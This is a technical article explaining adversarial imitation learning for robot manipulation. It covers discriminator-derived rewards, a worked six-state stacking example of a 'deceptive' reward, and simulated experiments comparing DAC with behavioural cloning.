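# Deceptive rewards in adversarial imitation learning for robotic manipulation

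## How adversarial imitation learning turns demonstrations into a reward

Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) is a family of methods for teaching robots and other automatic controllers from recorded examples of a task. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's recorded behaviour from the robot's own. The robot then practises by trial and error. Its reward is computed from the classifier's output and is higher when its movements more closely resemble the expert's. The engineer supplies demonstrations instead of writing a formula to score the task. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the approach in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and roboticists have since applied it to manipulation, which involves grasping, moving and fitting objects.

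In robotic manipulation, adversarial imitation learning sometimes produces a deceptive reward. The intended task may well earn the most reward, but a dead end earns more than unfinished attempts at the task. For example, a robot learning to stack one block on another may settle into hovering over the lower block with an empty gripper. Even when the demonstrations show correct stacking, they contain moments that look much like this, so hovering earns reward at every step. Early, clumsy attempts to pick up the first block earn less.

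### Reinforcement learning with two blocks

In *Learning from Guided Play*, Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2023) simulated a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, above a tray with a green block and a blue one. In one task, the arm has to stack the blocks. The *state*, s, describes the scene at one moment, including where the gripper is, how far its fingers are open and where each block lies. The *action*, a, is the command for the next moment, here a small displacement of the gripper and an instruction to open or close the fingers. A *policy*, π, assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. One attempt at the task is an *episode*, and its sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*.

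Reinforcement learning improves a policy through practice. After each action the robot receives a number, the reward r, and training aims for a high *return*, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At the common value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of an immediate one. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

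The Q-value of a correct action depends on how well the policy handles the steps that follow. For example, suppose a hand-written reward function gives a single reward of 1 when the blue block comes to rest on the green one, 50 steps after the grasp. With a discount factor of 0.99, closing the fingers around the blue block has a Q-value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, for a policy that always completes the stack. For a beginner's policy that always drops the block on the way, the same action in the same state has a Q-value of zero.

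A reward given only for completing the task gives an untrained robot very little to learn from, since random movements almost never stack blocks. Engineers can add intermediate rewards, for instance for moving the gripper closer to the block, but Ablett and colleagues point out that these are hard to design well and may need measurements that the environment does not supply.

### From copying actions to inferring a reward

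The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning (BC), which treats imitation as supervised learning. Each training example pairs a state with the expert's action in that state, and training adjusts the policy to bring its actions closer to the expert's, typically by reducing the average squared difference. BC needs no reward and no practice in the environment.

Behavioural cloning (BC) recovers poorly from its own errors. If the cloned policy stops the gripper a centimetre to the left of where the expert would have stopped, the next state is one that the demonstrations hardly cover. The policy's choice there is less reliable and may take it even further from the demonstrations. This is called compounding error. A policy that has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Ho and Ermon gave this as the reason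 BC tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. Tsuji, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics*, add that the risk grows when a policy commits to a block of actions at a time, as several recent systems do.

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Because such a reward ranks whole trajectories, the policy can learn through practice to recover from mistakes. However, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that many different rewards explain the same optimal behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, is consistent with any behaviour. The search also takes a lot of computation, since many of the older algorithms solve a complete reinforcement learning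 problem each time they adjust the reward.

Ho and Ermon developed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) to train a robot to act like an expert without first learning a reward function. GAIL alternates between improving a policy and improving a classifier. They took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another learns to tell them from real photographs.

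### One round of training

The classifier in AIL goes by the name of *discriminator*. Its output D, a number between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, published the variant that Ablett and colleagues later used as their AIL baseline. A round of Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) on the stacking task runs like this:

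1. The current policy controls the arm for one episode.
2. DAC adds every transition (the state, the action and the next state) to the *replay buffer*, which also holds the transitions of earlier episodes.
3. DAC draws one batch of state-action pairs from the replay buffer and one from the demonstrations, and adjusts the discriminator so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the learner's.
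4. DAC draws another batch from the replay buffer and computes a reward for each transition from the discriminator's latest output.
5. DAC moves each estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's action there, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values.

It repeats step 3 about as many times as the episode had time steps, does the same with steps 4 and 5, and then starts a new episode.

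The discriminator's training in step 3 minimises the loss

L(D) = −E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))] − E_expert[log D(s, a)],

where E stands for the average over a batch and log for the natural logarithm. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of 0.69 + 0.69, or 1.39. If it outputs 0.9 on the expert's pairs and 0.2 on the learner's, the loss falls to −log 0.9 − log 0.8, about 0.33. Ho and Ermon attached the labels the other way round, with a high D for the learner, so formulas from different papers can look reversed while describing the same procedure.

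DAC recomputes rewards in step 4 because the discriminator keeps changing. The same stored transition, such as the gripper descending over the blue block, can receive a high reward early in training and a much lower one later.

### Three formulas for the learned reward

The number that the policy receives, the *learned reward*, is a simple function of D. Three versions are common.

| Learned reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
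|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | positive above D = 0.5, negative below |

Ho and Ermon's original algorithm corresponds to the reward −log(1 − D), while log D comes from the original loss for generative adversarial networks. Fu and colleagues used log D − log(1 − D) in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method related to GAIL and designed to recover rewards that transfer to changed environments. Kostrikov and colleagues use the same formula in their listing of DAC, and so do Ablett and colleagues.

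All three rewards rise with D, so they rank actions in the same order by how expert they look, but the gaps in reward between actions differ in size. Between D = 0.9 and D = 0.99, −log(1 − D) rises from 2.30 to 4.61, while log D rises by less than 0.1. Near D = 0, log D changes sharply and −log(1 − D) barely changes, so log D better separates bad actions from terrible ones. The sign also matters, because a reward that is always positive favours long episodes and one that is always negative favours short ones.

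### Matching the expert's distribution

The theory behind GAIL concerns frequencies. Any policy visits each combination of state and action with a certain frequency, and Ho and Ermon work with a discounted version of it, the occupancy measure:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), summed over all time steps t.

In words, this is how often the policy reaches state s, with early visits weighted more heavily, times the probability of choosing a there. Ho and Ermon proved that, leaving aside an optional term that rewards randomness, GAIL's objective amounts to making the learner's occupancy measure as close as possible to the expert's. They measure closeness by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a perfect match would mean that the robot acts as the expert does. On the stacking task, it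 would reach, grip, lift, carry and release in the same proportions as in the demonstrations, and it would have to grip the block before carrying it because the reverse is physically impossible.

The discriminator makes this comparison pair by pair. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when

D(s, a) = p_expert(s, a) / (p_expert(s, a) + p_learner(s, a)),

where each p is the share of time that the expert or the learner spends on that pair. Substituting this into log D − log(1 − D) gives the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. Suppose that the expert spends 10% of its steps lowering the open gripper around the blue block and the learner only 2%. Then D is 0.83 and the reward is log 5, or 1.61. When the learner's share reaches 10%, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to zero. At 30% the reward is −1.10. In this ideal case, overdoing something that the expert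 does makes it pay less.

Once the policy's behaviour fully matches the expert's, D equals 0.5 everywhere and the reward favours no action over another. Fu and colleagues concluded from this that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward outside its own training run. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, holds that GAIL does not fully count as inverse reinforcement learning because it recovers no reward function. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), matching constrains where the policy goes, but the expert's reward cannot be recovered from the result. The theory describes the end point of training and does not guarantee that, halfway there, the learned reward ranks clumsy attempts by how close they come to a finished stack.

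GAIL and DAC also differ in what they compare with the expert. In every round, GAIL collects fresh trajectories from the current policy and uses them for one update of the discriminator and one of the policy. This keeps the comparison faithful to the theory but requires a lot of practice. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL could learn most of the standard simulated tasks from as few as 200 expert transitions, taken from four trajectories, but needed up to 25 million steps of the robot's own practice. DAC reuses stored transitions, which reduced the practice by a factor of about ten on average, and it outperformed GAIL on every one of these tasks within the first million steps.

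DAC's discriminator, however, compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies that have acted so far. In principle, weighting each stored pair by how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the mixture, would correct for this. Kostrikov and colleagues judged these weights hard to estimate and likely to make training noisy, and found that DAC worked well without them. But omitting them weakens the self-correction in the ideal case above. If a policy suddenly starts spending most of its time in one place, that place makes up only a small part of a large replay buffer at first, so its reward declines slowly.

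### What contact adds to the difficulty

In *contact-rich manipulation*, the outcome depends on touching, gripping, sliding or fitting objects. Tsuji and colleagues describe it as continuous and complex interaction between a robot and its surroundings that often requires careful force control at one or more points. Their standard example is putting a peg into a hole, where the right force depends on the position, angle and material of the parts and the clearance between them.

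Small position errors can make such tasks fail. A gripper that closes a centimetre too high misses the object, while a walking robot usually keeps walking after placing its foot a centimetre off. Insertion can require even more precision. In one application that Tsuji and colleagues cite, an industrial arm trained with GAIL inserted a peg with a clearance of 6 micrometres, about a tenth of the width of a human hair. Ablett and colleagues' simulated insertion task allows less than a millimetre.

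Grasping is also a bottleneck. A block can be in many positions on the tray and many in the air, but a two-fingered arm can move it from the tray into the air only by closing its fingers around it. Random movements rarely produce a grasp. Even after a policy finds one, it must still lift, carry and release the block correctly to stack it, and until it does, the Q-value of grasping may be low.

The discriminator's task is also hard in manipulation because, as Ablett and colleagues note, the difference between an expert and a non-expert state-action pair is often subtle. A gripper positioned correctly around a block differs from one slightly too far forward by only a few millimetres in one or two coordinates. With a finite set of demonstrations, nearly every pair the robot produces is new, so the discriminator has to score it by its resemblance to pairs in the training data and may give the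 two gripper positions almost the same D. Cameras may not help it distinguish them, because images do not measure force directly and, as Tsuji and colleagues point out, the robot's hand often hides the point of contact.

### The record so far

The experiments in the founding papers hardly tested any of this. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. On the more complex simulated bodies, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on the humanoid it matched the expert, while BC never passed 60%. The exception was Reacher, a task of moving a simple arm's tip to a target, where BC needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. None of the nine tasks involved picking anything up. Kostrikov and colleagues came closer with a simulated Kuka arm that learned from human demonstrations to reach for a block and to push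 one block next to another, but neither task required grasping.

By 2025 AIL was one of several approaches in contact-rich robotics. Tsuji and colleagues credit it with results in pick-and-place and assembly, but they describe BC as particularly influential, helped by large collections of robot data. They also report that diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one, have outperformed GAIL on contact-rich tasks, though they give no figures. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider shift toward combining imitation and reinforcement learning with large language and vision-language models.

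AIL is attractive among imitation learning methods because the robot encounters its own mistakes during training and can learn to correct them. This practice wears out real hardware, and it helps only if the reward favors the right behavior. Tsuji and colleagues describe the discriminator as the source of a "robust and stable reward signal", but Ablett and colleagues found that DAC, an AIL method, did worse than plain BC on simulated manipulation tasks with equal amounts of expert data.

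## How partial agreement with the expert traps the learner

Ablett and colleagues attribute DAC's poor results to a *deceptive reward*, which is higher for a dead end, such as hovering over the green block, than for incomplete attempts at the correct behavior. A learner that improves gradually can settle into the dead end even though a better policy exists.

### Deceptive and misspecified rewards

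The term "deceptive reward" comes from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning. Its example is a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. A reward given only on arrival is *sparse*, because the robot may need many correct moves before it receives anything. A reward for reducing the straight-line distance gives feedback at every step and is highest at the machine, but it may lead the robot into a dead end, such as an alcove where every way out first takes it further from the machine.

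They cite *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, a 2011 chapter by two of their co-authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, for the word "deceptive". In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) trace the idea to Goldberg's 1987 work on evolutionary algorithms, which search by varying and selecting candidate solutions. Goldberg called a problem deceptive if combining small pieces of good solutions does not lead to the best one. Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows the objective will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. They illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, which tightens when the wearer pulls and loosens only when the wearer pushes the fingers further in. They argue that the objective often fails to reward the stepping stones that lead to it.

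Adversarial imitation learning should be less prone to this problem because the expert demonstrates the intermediate steps. Grasping the blue block is one of them, and a good discriminator rewards it. The learner's trap therefore needs a different explanation from the finger trap.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish deception from reward hacking, in which a robot maximises its reward through behaviour that nobody intended, such as driving through a wall to reach the coffee machine. A reward that makes such behaviour optimal is *misspecified*. With unlimited practice and computation, a learner would eventually find the intended behaviour under a deceptive reward, but under a misspecified one it would find the wrong behaviour more reliably than a weak learner does. Better exploration can therefore solve the problem of a deceptive reward but not a misspecified one.

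Deception therefore depends on the learner as well as the reward. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Deceptive Games* about video games with known rules, where an exhaustive search would always find the best strategy. They built games to mislead game-playing programs. Every program they tested was misled by several kinds of deception, but different programs had different weaknesses.

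### A stacking task with six states

To show how a deceptive reward can arise from flawless demonstrations, Ablett and colleagues reduced stacking to six states:

1. The arm is in its starting position.
2. The gripper has reached the blue block.
3. The gripper has grasped it.
4. The gripper has lifted it.
5. The gripper is hovering over the green block.
6. The blue block has dropped.

The expert moves from state 1 through 2, 3 and 4 to 5 and then stays there. The learner can also jump straight from state 1 to state 5 without the block, or lose the block on the way, which sends it to state 6 and then back to state 1. An episode lasts five steps, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

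The true reward is +1 for each step the learner stays in state 5, −5 for taking the shortcut from state 1 to state 5, and zero for everything else. The learner never receives this reward. Instead, it receives a learned reward from a discriminator that Ablett and colleagues assume is perfect. The discriminator gives +1 for every state-action pair in the demonstration and −1 for every other pair.

| Episode | States visited | Learned rewards | Learned return | True return |
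|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's path | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | 5 | 1 |
| Shortcut to hovering | 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | −1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | 3 | −1 |
| First failed attempt | 1, 2, 6, 1, 5, 5 | +1, −1, −1, −1, +1 | −1 | −4 |
| Second failed attempt | 1, 2, 3, 6, 1, 5 | +1, +1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Dropping before the grasp, no shortcut | 1, 2, 6, 1, 2, 6 | +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 | −1 | 0 |
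| Dropping after the grasp, no shortcut | 1, 2, 3, 6, 1, 2 | +1, +1, −1, −1, +1 | 1 | 0 |

The first four episodes come from the paper, and the last two are variations on its failed attempts. Both rewards rank the expert's path first, but they rank different episodes second. Under the true reward, a learner that keeps dropping the block and never takes the shortcut earns 0, more than the shortcut's −1. Under the learned reward, the same learner earns −1 or 1, less than the shortcut's 3. The paper's own failed attempts rank below the shortcut under both rewards because each ends by taking it.

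Only one of the shortcut's five steps departs from the demonstration. In the other four, the learner repeats the expert's final action in the expert's final state. The discriminator scores each state-action pair separately, regardless of how the learner reached that state.

Ablett and colleagues then trained a simple learner on this reward. It stores a Q-value for each action in each state, all zero at first, and usually takes the action with the highest value but occasionally a random one. After its first episode, which was the shortcut, the shortcut had a Q-value of 2.7 in state 1 and reaching for the blue block was still at zero. The next two episodes, the failed attempts in the table, left the shortcut at 0.49 and reaching at 0.13, so the learner still preferred the shortcut. The exact values depend on how often and in what order the updates run. The learner had not yet lifted or carried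 the block, so its Q-values did not reflect the +1 that each of those steps would have earned.

### Why the right route looks worse

A learner that knew the rewards and compared only the immediate ones would avoid this trap. Reaching for the blue block gives a reward of +1, while the shortcut gives −1. In each later state, the expert's action gives a higher reward than dropping the block, so the learner would follow the expert throughout.

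Anderson and colleagues distinguish a *greed trap*, in which a small early reward puts a larger later one out of reach, from a *smoothness trap*, in which the best solution lies close to many bad ones. Their game DeceptiZelda has a safe path to a small prize and a path past moving enemies to a large one. Most attempts at the second path end in a loss, so a program that samples only a few of them may stop trying it. The stacking example is closer to the smoothness trap, since correct grasping lies next to many ways of dropping the block.

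The learner must also be skilled before the expert's path has a higher expected return than the shortcut. Suppose it completes that path with probability p, earning 5, and otherwise earns −1. Its expected learned return is 5p − (1 − p), or 6p − 1, which exceeds the shortcut's 3 only when p is above two thirds, far above a beginner's success rate.

In relative terms, the shortcut's reward gets closer to the expert's as episodes get longer. Over T steps, the expert's path earns T and the shortcut earns T − 2. The shortcut therefore earns 60% of the maximum at five steps, 80% at ten and 99.4% at 360, the length of an episode in Ablett and colleagues' robot simulation. The absolute gap remains 2, and a long episode gives the learner time to try again after a mistake, but a learner that drops the block once and then completes the task earns only T − 4. The expert's path beats the shortcut only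 if the learner drops the block, on average, less than once every two episodes.

The comparison with the true reward is less robust because it depends on episode length. Over T steps, the shortcut gets a total true reward of T − 6 and endless dropping gets 0, so the shortcut also scores higher under the true reward in episodes longer than six steps. This happens because the example's "true" reward is positive for hovering without the block, and the one-off penalty of 5 outweighs that reward only in short episodes.

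### Hovering with and without the block

This oddity arises because the definition of state 5 covers hovering over the green block whether or not the blue block is there, so two physically different situations share one label.

Splitting state 5 into two states removes the trap. One means hovering over a finished stack, and the other means hovering over the green block alone. The expert visits only the first. A perfect discriminator now gives −1 to all five steps of the shortcut, for a return of −5, the lowest of any episode in the table. The expert's path still earns 5, and the learner that keeps dropping the block still earns −1 or 1. Lengthening the episode no longer helps the shortcut, because it then earns −T.

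The six-state example thus proves that missing information can make a learned reward deceptive. It does not explain the hovering robot, whose state contains 59 numbers, including the positions of both blocks, their offsets from the gripper and the offset between the two blocks. A perfect discriminator could use these to distinguish an empty hover from a finished stack.

The fixed rewards of +1 and −1 are another simplification. Ablett and colleagues describe them as the AIRL reward, but the actual formula gives graded values. With an ideal discriminator, the reward for a state-action pair is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's share of that pair to the learner's.

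Applied to the learner's first three episodes, the formula gives a very different picture. The 15 stored steps include five of staying in state 5, two of reaching and one of grasping, while each of these actions takes up a fifth of the expert's steps. The ideal reward is therefore:

- staying in state 5: log(0.20 / 0.33) = −0.51
- reaching for the blue block: log(0.20 / 0.13) = 0.41
- grasping it: log(0.20 / 0.07) = 1.10

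The overused action already has a lower reward than the neglected ones. The reward for jumping from state 1 to state 5, which the expert never does, would be negative without limit. An ideal discriminator would have removed the trap after three episodes, even without splitting state 5.

The theory does suggest why a partial match can look acceptable while the learner is still far from a full one. *Braxlines* (2021), a toolkit for designing robot behaviour with reinforcement learning, associates the AIRL formula with the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

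KL(learner ‖ expert) = Σ p_learner · log(p_learner / p_expert),

summed over all state-action pairs. *f-IRL* (2020) objects that the original AIRL, with its specially structured discriminator, does not truly minimise this quantity, but the objection does not apply to an ordinary discriminator like the one in DAC. Each term carries the learner's share as its weight, so a pair that the expert visits and the learner never does contributes nothing. A learner that spent all its time on one of the expert's five pairs would have a reverse divergence of log 5, or 1.61. The forward divergence, which uses the expert's shares as weights, would be infinite.

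According to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), minimising the reverse divergence tends to produce *mode-seeking* behaviour, in which the learner concentrates on part of the expert's distribution instead of covering all of it. The paper presents this as an advantage when demonstrations are few. It is probably less of an advantage in stacking, where the final part of the task is worthless without the earlier parts. Even so, fully matching the expert would reduce the divergence to zero, so mode-seeking explains at most why the learner stops early.

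### What would have to be true on a robot

The trap can persist in a state that records both blocks only if the discriminator gives similar outputs for hovering with an empty gripper and for a finished stack. Ablett and colleagues infer from the high Q-values of hovering that it earned reward. They do not report the discriminator's output with the blue block in different places, so the cause of the similarity is open to interpretation.

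Smooth generalisation is a plausible cause. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) studies methods that, like DAC, learn from stored experience. It reports that they perform well only if the learned reward is locally Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that for nearby inputs x and y

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

for some constant K. In other words, the reward may not change steeply. Ablett and colleagues encourage this with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the discriminator's loss that discourages steep changes in its output.

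A rough calculation shows how little a smooth reward might distinguish a finished stack from an empty hover. Just after the expert releases the blue block, the open gripper is above the green block, much as it is in an empty hover. The main difference is the position of the blue block. Suppose that in the hover it is 15 cm away on the tray. This displacement appears four times in the robot's state, in the block's own position and in its offsets from the gripper, the green block and the insertion slot. Measured in metres, the distance between the two states is therefore √4 × 0.15, or 0.30. If K is 1, the value towards which the usual gradient penalty pushes the slope, the two rewards can differ by at most 0.30. If D is 0.9 for the finished stack, it must then be at least 0.87 for the empty hover.

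These numbers are only illustrative, because the penalty does not enforce a strict limit, the network may receive rescaled inputs, and Ablett and colleagues did not report the slope. But they show that the state can contain the decisive information while the reward hardly responds to it. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes a contrasting fault in robots that learn from camera images, where the discriminator relies on visual features irrelevant to the task.

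Successful grasps must also be scarce in the learner's own experience. Ecoffet and colleagues provide separate evidence that such scarcity is realistic. Their simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it was rewarded only for success. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm never received that reward in a billion frames of training. A second learner received bonuses for reaching new situations, including touching the object, but still did not learn to grasp reliably in the same number of frames. Neither learner had demonstrations, so these results are evidence that grasps can be scarce but provide little evidence about discriminators.

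Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation. In Ablett and colleagues' version of DAC, the policy and the Q-function also trained on the expert's transitions, which made up a tenth of each batch at first and less later. Those transitions included good grasps, yet DAC performed poorly with or without them. In the six-state example, by contrast, storing the expert's path would have let the learner propagate the rewards back from state 5 to state 1. Reaching would then have been worth 5 over the episode, compared with 3 for the shortcut.

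This may be because the two learners calculate future rewards differently. The six-state learner calculates them as if it will take the best known action at every later step. DAC calculates them as if it will keep following its current policy, so if that policy still drops blocks, the value of grasping can stay low even when the stored data contain a perfect grasp. This is an inference from the two update rules, and Ablett and colleagues did not test it separately.

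### The loop between exploration and reward

In a 2021 workshop version of their paper, Ablett and colleagues hypothesized that insufficient exploration caused AIL's poor results. By 2023 they described a feedback loop in which poor early exploration leads to a deceptive reward, which makes exploration worse. The six-state example supports only the second half of this loop, the effect of a deceptive reward on exploration. Its learned reward is fixed, so the shortcut is over-rewarded before the learner takes a step, and exploration changes the Q-values but not the reward.

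In DAC, exploration can change the reward because the discriminator trains on the replay buffer. A plausible version of the loop on the stacking robot runs as follows:

1. Early episodes contain many clumsy approaches to the blue block and hardly any grasps.
2. The discriminator learns to give these approaches a low D. Because it generalises smoothly, it also lowers D for correct grasps only millimetres away.
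3. The expert's examples of a finished stack keep D fairly high above the green block, and Q-values there rise.
4. The policy shifts towards hovering and makes fewer approaches to the blue block, so neither the discriminator nor the Q-function receives much new evidence about grasping.

Ablett and colleagues observed that the learner explored little at the start of this sequence and hovered at the end, but the steps in between are inference.

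Hovering also tends to lower its own reward, because it fills the replay buffer with the learner's own examples of hovering. In the stacking runs, the buffer had room for all two million transitions, so old experience never left it. Suppose hovering makes up 20% of the expert's data, and a learner spends 100,000 steps on other behaviour and then hovers at every step. After another 25,000 steps, or about 70 episodes, hovering would also make up 20% of the buffer. From then on, the ideal reward for hovering would be negative.

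With a real discriminator, this correction may be too weak. Lowering D for an empty hover also tends to lower it for the finished stack nearby, which increases the loss on the expert's data. The learner can also vary the height and position of its hover, so that its samples don't quickly accumulate in any one region. Even if hovering earns a negative reward, the learner will keep doing it if it estimates that grasping has a lower value.

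The learner in the example would probably not stay trapped for long. With about two choices in each state on the expert's path, random actions would complete the path's first four moves roughly once in 16 episodes. But the simulated robot chooses a new action 20 times a second for 18 seconds. Its training includes a bonus for randomness, but small variations around a hovering position seldom lead it to move to the other block, descend and grasp it.

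*Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method in *First return, then explore*, names two ways a learner can lose a promising route. In *detachment*, it stops visiting a promising region and forgets how to return. In *derailment*, its random exploratory actions prevent it from getting back there. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect derailment in the shelf experiment, where the learner had to reach and hold the object before it could discover anything further. A stacking policy that has drifted towards hovering could have both problems. An extra task that rewards moving along the expert's path would interrupt this drift, as Ablett and colleagues argue for their six-state example.

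To help identify why a policy is trapped, an experimenter could fix the gripper above the green block, move the blue block around the tray, and record D. If D stayed high, the discriminator would be failing to separate the two kinds of hovering. If D fell sharply and the robot still hovered, the more likely cause would be the robot's estimates of the value of a grasp.

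## What the stacking and insertion experiments found

The hovering robot comes from a larger set of simulated experiments in which Ablett and colleagues compared DAC with behavioural cloning on four block-moving tasks. DAC did very poorly on all four. This is good evidence that adversarial imitation can fail at manipulation even with thousands of expert examples. The cause of the failure is less certain, partly because of how they configured DAC.

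### Four tasks with two blocks

The simulation runs in PyBullet, a physics engine. Each block is a 4 cm cube weighing 100 g. The flat part of the tray measures 30 cm by 30 cm, and its sloped edges keep the blocks within the arm's reach. The tray has a blue zone and a green zone, each 8 cm square, with a slot in the middle that is 4.1 cm wide and 1 cm deep. A centred block has half a millimetre of clearance on each side.

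An episode usually starts with the blocks in random poses and the open gripper between 5 and 14.5 cm above the tray. The policy has 18 seconds, or 360 steps, to complete the task.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | Put the blue block on the green one | The blue block touches the green block but not the tray or the gripper |
| Unstack-Stack | Do the same when the green block starts on top of the blue one | Same as Stack |
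| Bring | Move the blue block to the blue zone | The block is within 3 cm of its fully inserted position and touches the tray but not the gripper |
| Insert | Fit the blue block into the blue slot | Same as Bring, but within 2.5 mm |

The condition must hold for half a second, so a block that immediately slides off a stack does not count. In Insert, a block can come within 2.5 mm of the target only by entering the slot. The robot must let go of the block in every task.

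Of the 59 numbers in the state, 41 describe where the blocks are and how they are moving, and the other 18 come from the robot itself, including the forces at its wrist. A real robot would have to estimate the block data from cameras or other sensors. The simulator gives every method the exact positions, so poor perception cannot explain a failure in these experiments.

### The expert and the training budget

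The expert was a policy that Ablett and colleagues trained using handwritten rewards and Scheduled Auxiliary Control, a reinforcement learning method in which an agent practises several tasks at once. The stacking reward had terms for the blue block's distance from the spot above the green one, for lifting the block, for closing the gripper near it, and for opening the gripper and moving away once the stack was finished.

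The researchers would have preferred a simpler reward, but training with it would have taken too long. Scheduled Auxiliary Control had originally needed 64.8 million steps to learn stacking from sparse rewards, which they estimated would take more than a month on their fastest machine. Even with the detailed rewards, training stalled on the harder tasks until they started it from a policy that could already move a block. So these tasks are hard to learn by trial and error even without a discriminator.

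DAC and ordinary BC each received 6,000 state-action pairs from the expert (five minutes of movement) for Stack, Unstack-Stack and Bring, and 7,000 for Insert. Ablett and colleagues also tested a multitask version of BC, which trains one network on the main task and on simple auxiliary tasks such as reaching and lifting. It received the same total amount of data but only 1,000 pairs per task.

Some of the expert data consisted of final states, each paired with an action of zero. According to the notes Ablett and colleagues published with their code, a set of 1,000 pairs contains 800 ordinary pairs and 200 of these final-state pairs. The final states matter for interpreting the hovering.

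DAC trained for two million steps on each task except Insert, which took four million. Two million steps correspond to about 5,600 episodes, or 28 hours of continuous movement. On one GPU, training took about 12 hours for DAC and 3 hours for BC.

Ablett and colleagues froze the policy every 100,000 steps and tested it from 50 random starting positions. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds. With 50 episodes, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a single evaluation is fairly noisy, but consistent failure across five seeds is harder to attribute to chance.

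### Why behavioural cloning did better

Single-task BC outperformed DAC with the same amount of expert data. On Bring, it also matched Learning from Guided Play, the method Ablett and colleagues proposed. On the other three tasks, only Learning from Guided Play reached the expert's level. Success rates are shown as learning curves without exact values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps.

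Multitask BC fell well short of guided play on all four tasks, perhaps partly because it had only 1,000 examples of the main task. It did reasonably well on many of the auxiliary tasks, such as lifting, but its performance on many of them slowly declined as training continued. Ablett and colleagues interpret this decline as mild overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely.

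BC's lead over DAC contradicts earlier comparisons, including those by Ho and Ermon and by Kostrikov and colleagues. One difference is how long BC trained. Earlier work commonly used *early stopping*, which ends training when the error on a set-aside portion of the expert data stops improving. Ablett and colleagues instead gave BC as many updates as DAC. Over two million updates of 256 examples each, BC went through its full set of 6,000 about 85,000 times.

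Ablett and colleagues then tested early stopping on Stack. This version of BC trained on 70% of the data and stopped once its error on the other 30% had not improved for 100 passes. It did much worse than the version that trained for the full two million updates. Some of AIL's advantage in earlier studies may have come from stopping BC too soon, although they did not repeat the walking and balancing tasks from those studies. The early-stopped version also had less training data, which may explain part of the gap.

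The held-out error may be a poor guide to success because it averages over all the expert's states. Closing the gripper at the right moment takes only a few steps of an episode, so a policy can get much better at it while the average error hardly changes. A policy can also become slightly worse at predicting movements through open space, which raises the error but rarely causes a failure.

BC also avoids the problem that DAC seems to get stuck on. Every grasp in the demonstrations is a direct example of what to do, so BC does not have to discover grasping by chance or estimate its value. Using a trained policy as the expert probably helped BC too, because such a policy tends to act consistently in similar situations, and here it used the same state information as the BC policy.

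### Snapshots of the stacking robot

To see what DAC had learned instead, Ablett and colleagues examined an average-performing Stack run after 200,000, 400,000, 600,000 and 800,000 steps. Each time, they started the blocks and gripper in the same representative position and recorded one episode with the policy's usual randomness.

DAC never learned to reach the blue block, let alone grasp it. It ended up moving to the green block and hovering nearby. After 200,000 steps, or about 550 episodes, its Q-values were already high for positions above the green block, and its preferred movements led there. By then, guided play had learned to reach and push the blue block.

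These high Q-values are only indirect evidence that hovering earned reward, because Q-values are estimates and can be wrong. In early experiments with guided play, Ablett and colleagues found that Q-values sometimes grew unrealistically large. They attributed this to very large differences between the discriminator's outputs for expert and learner data at the start of training. Each Q-value update uses other Q-value estimates, so large errors can grow quickly.

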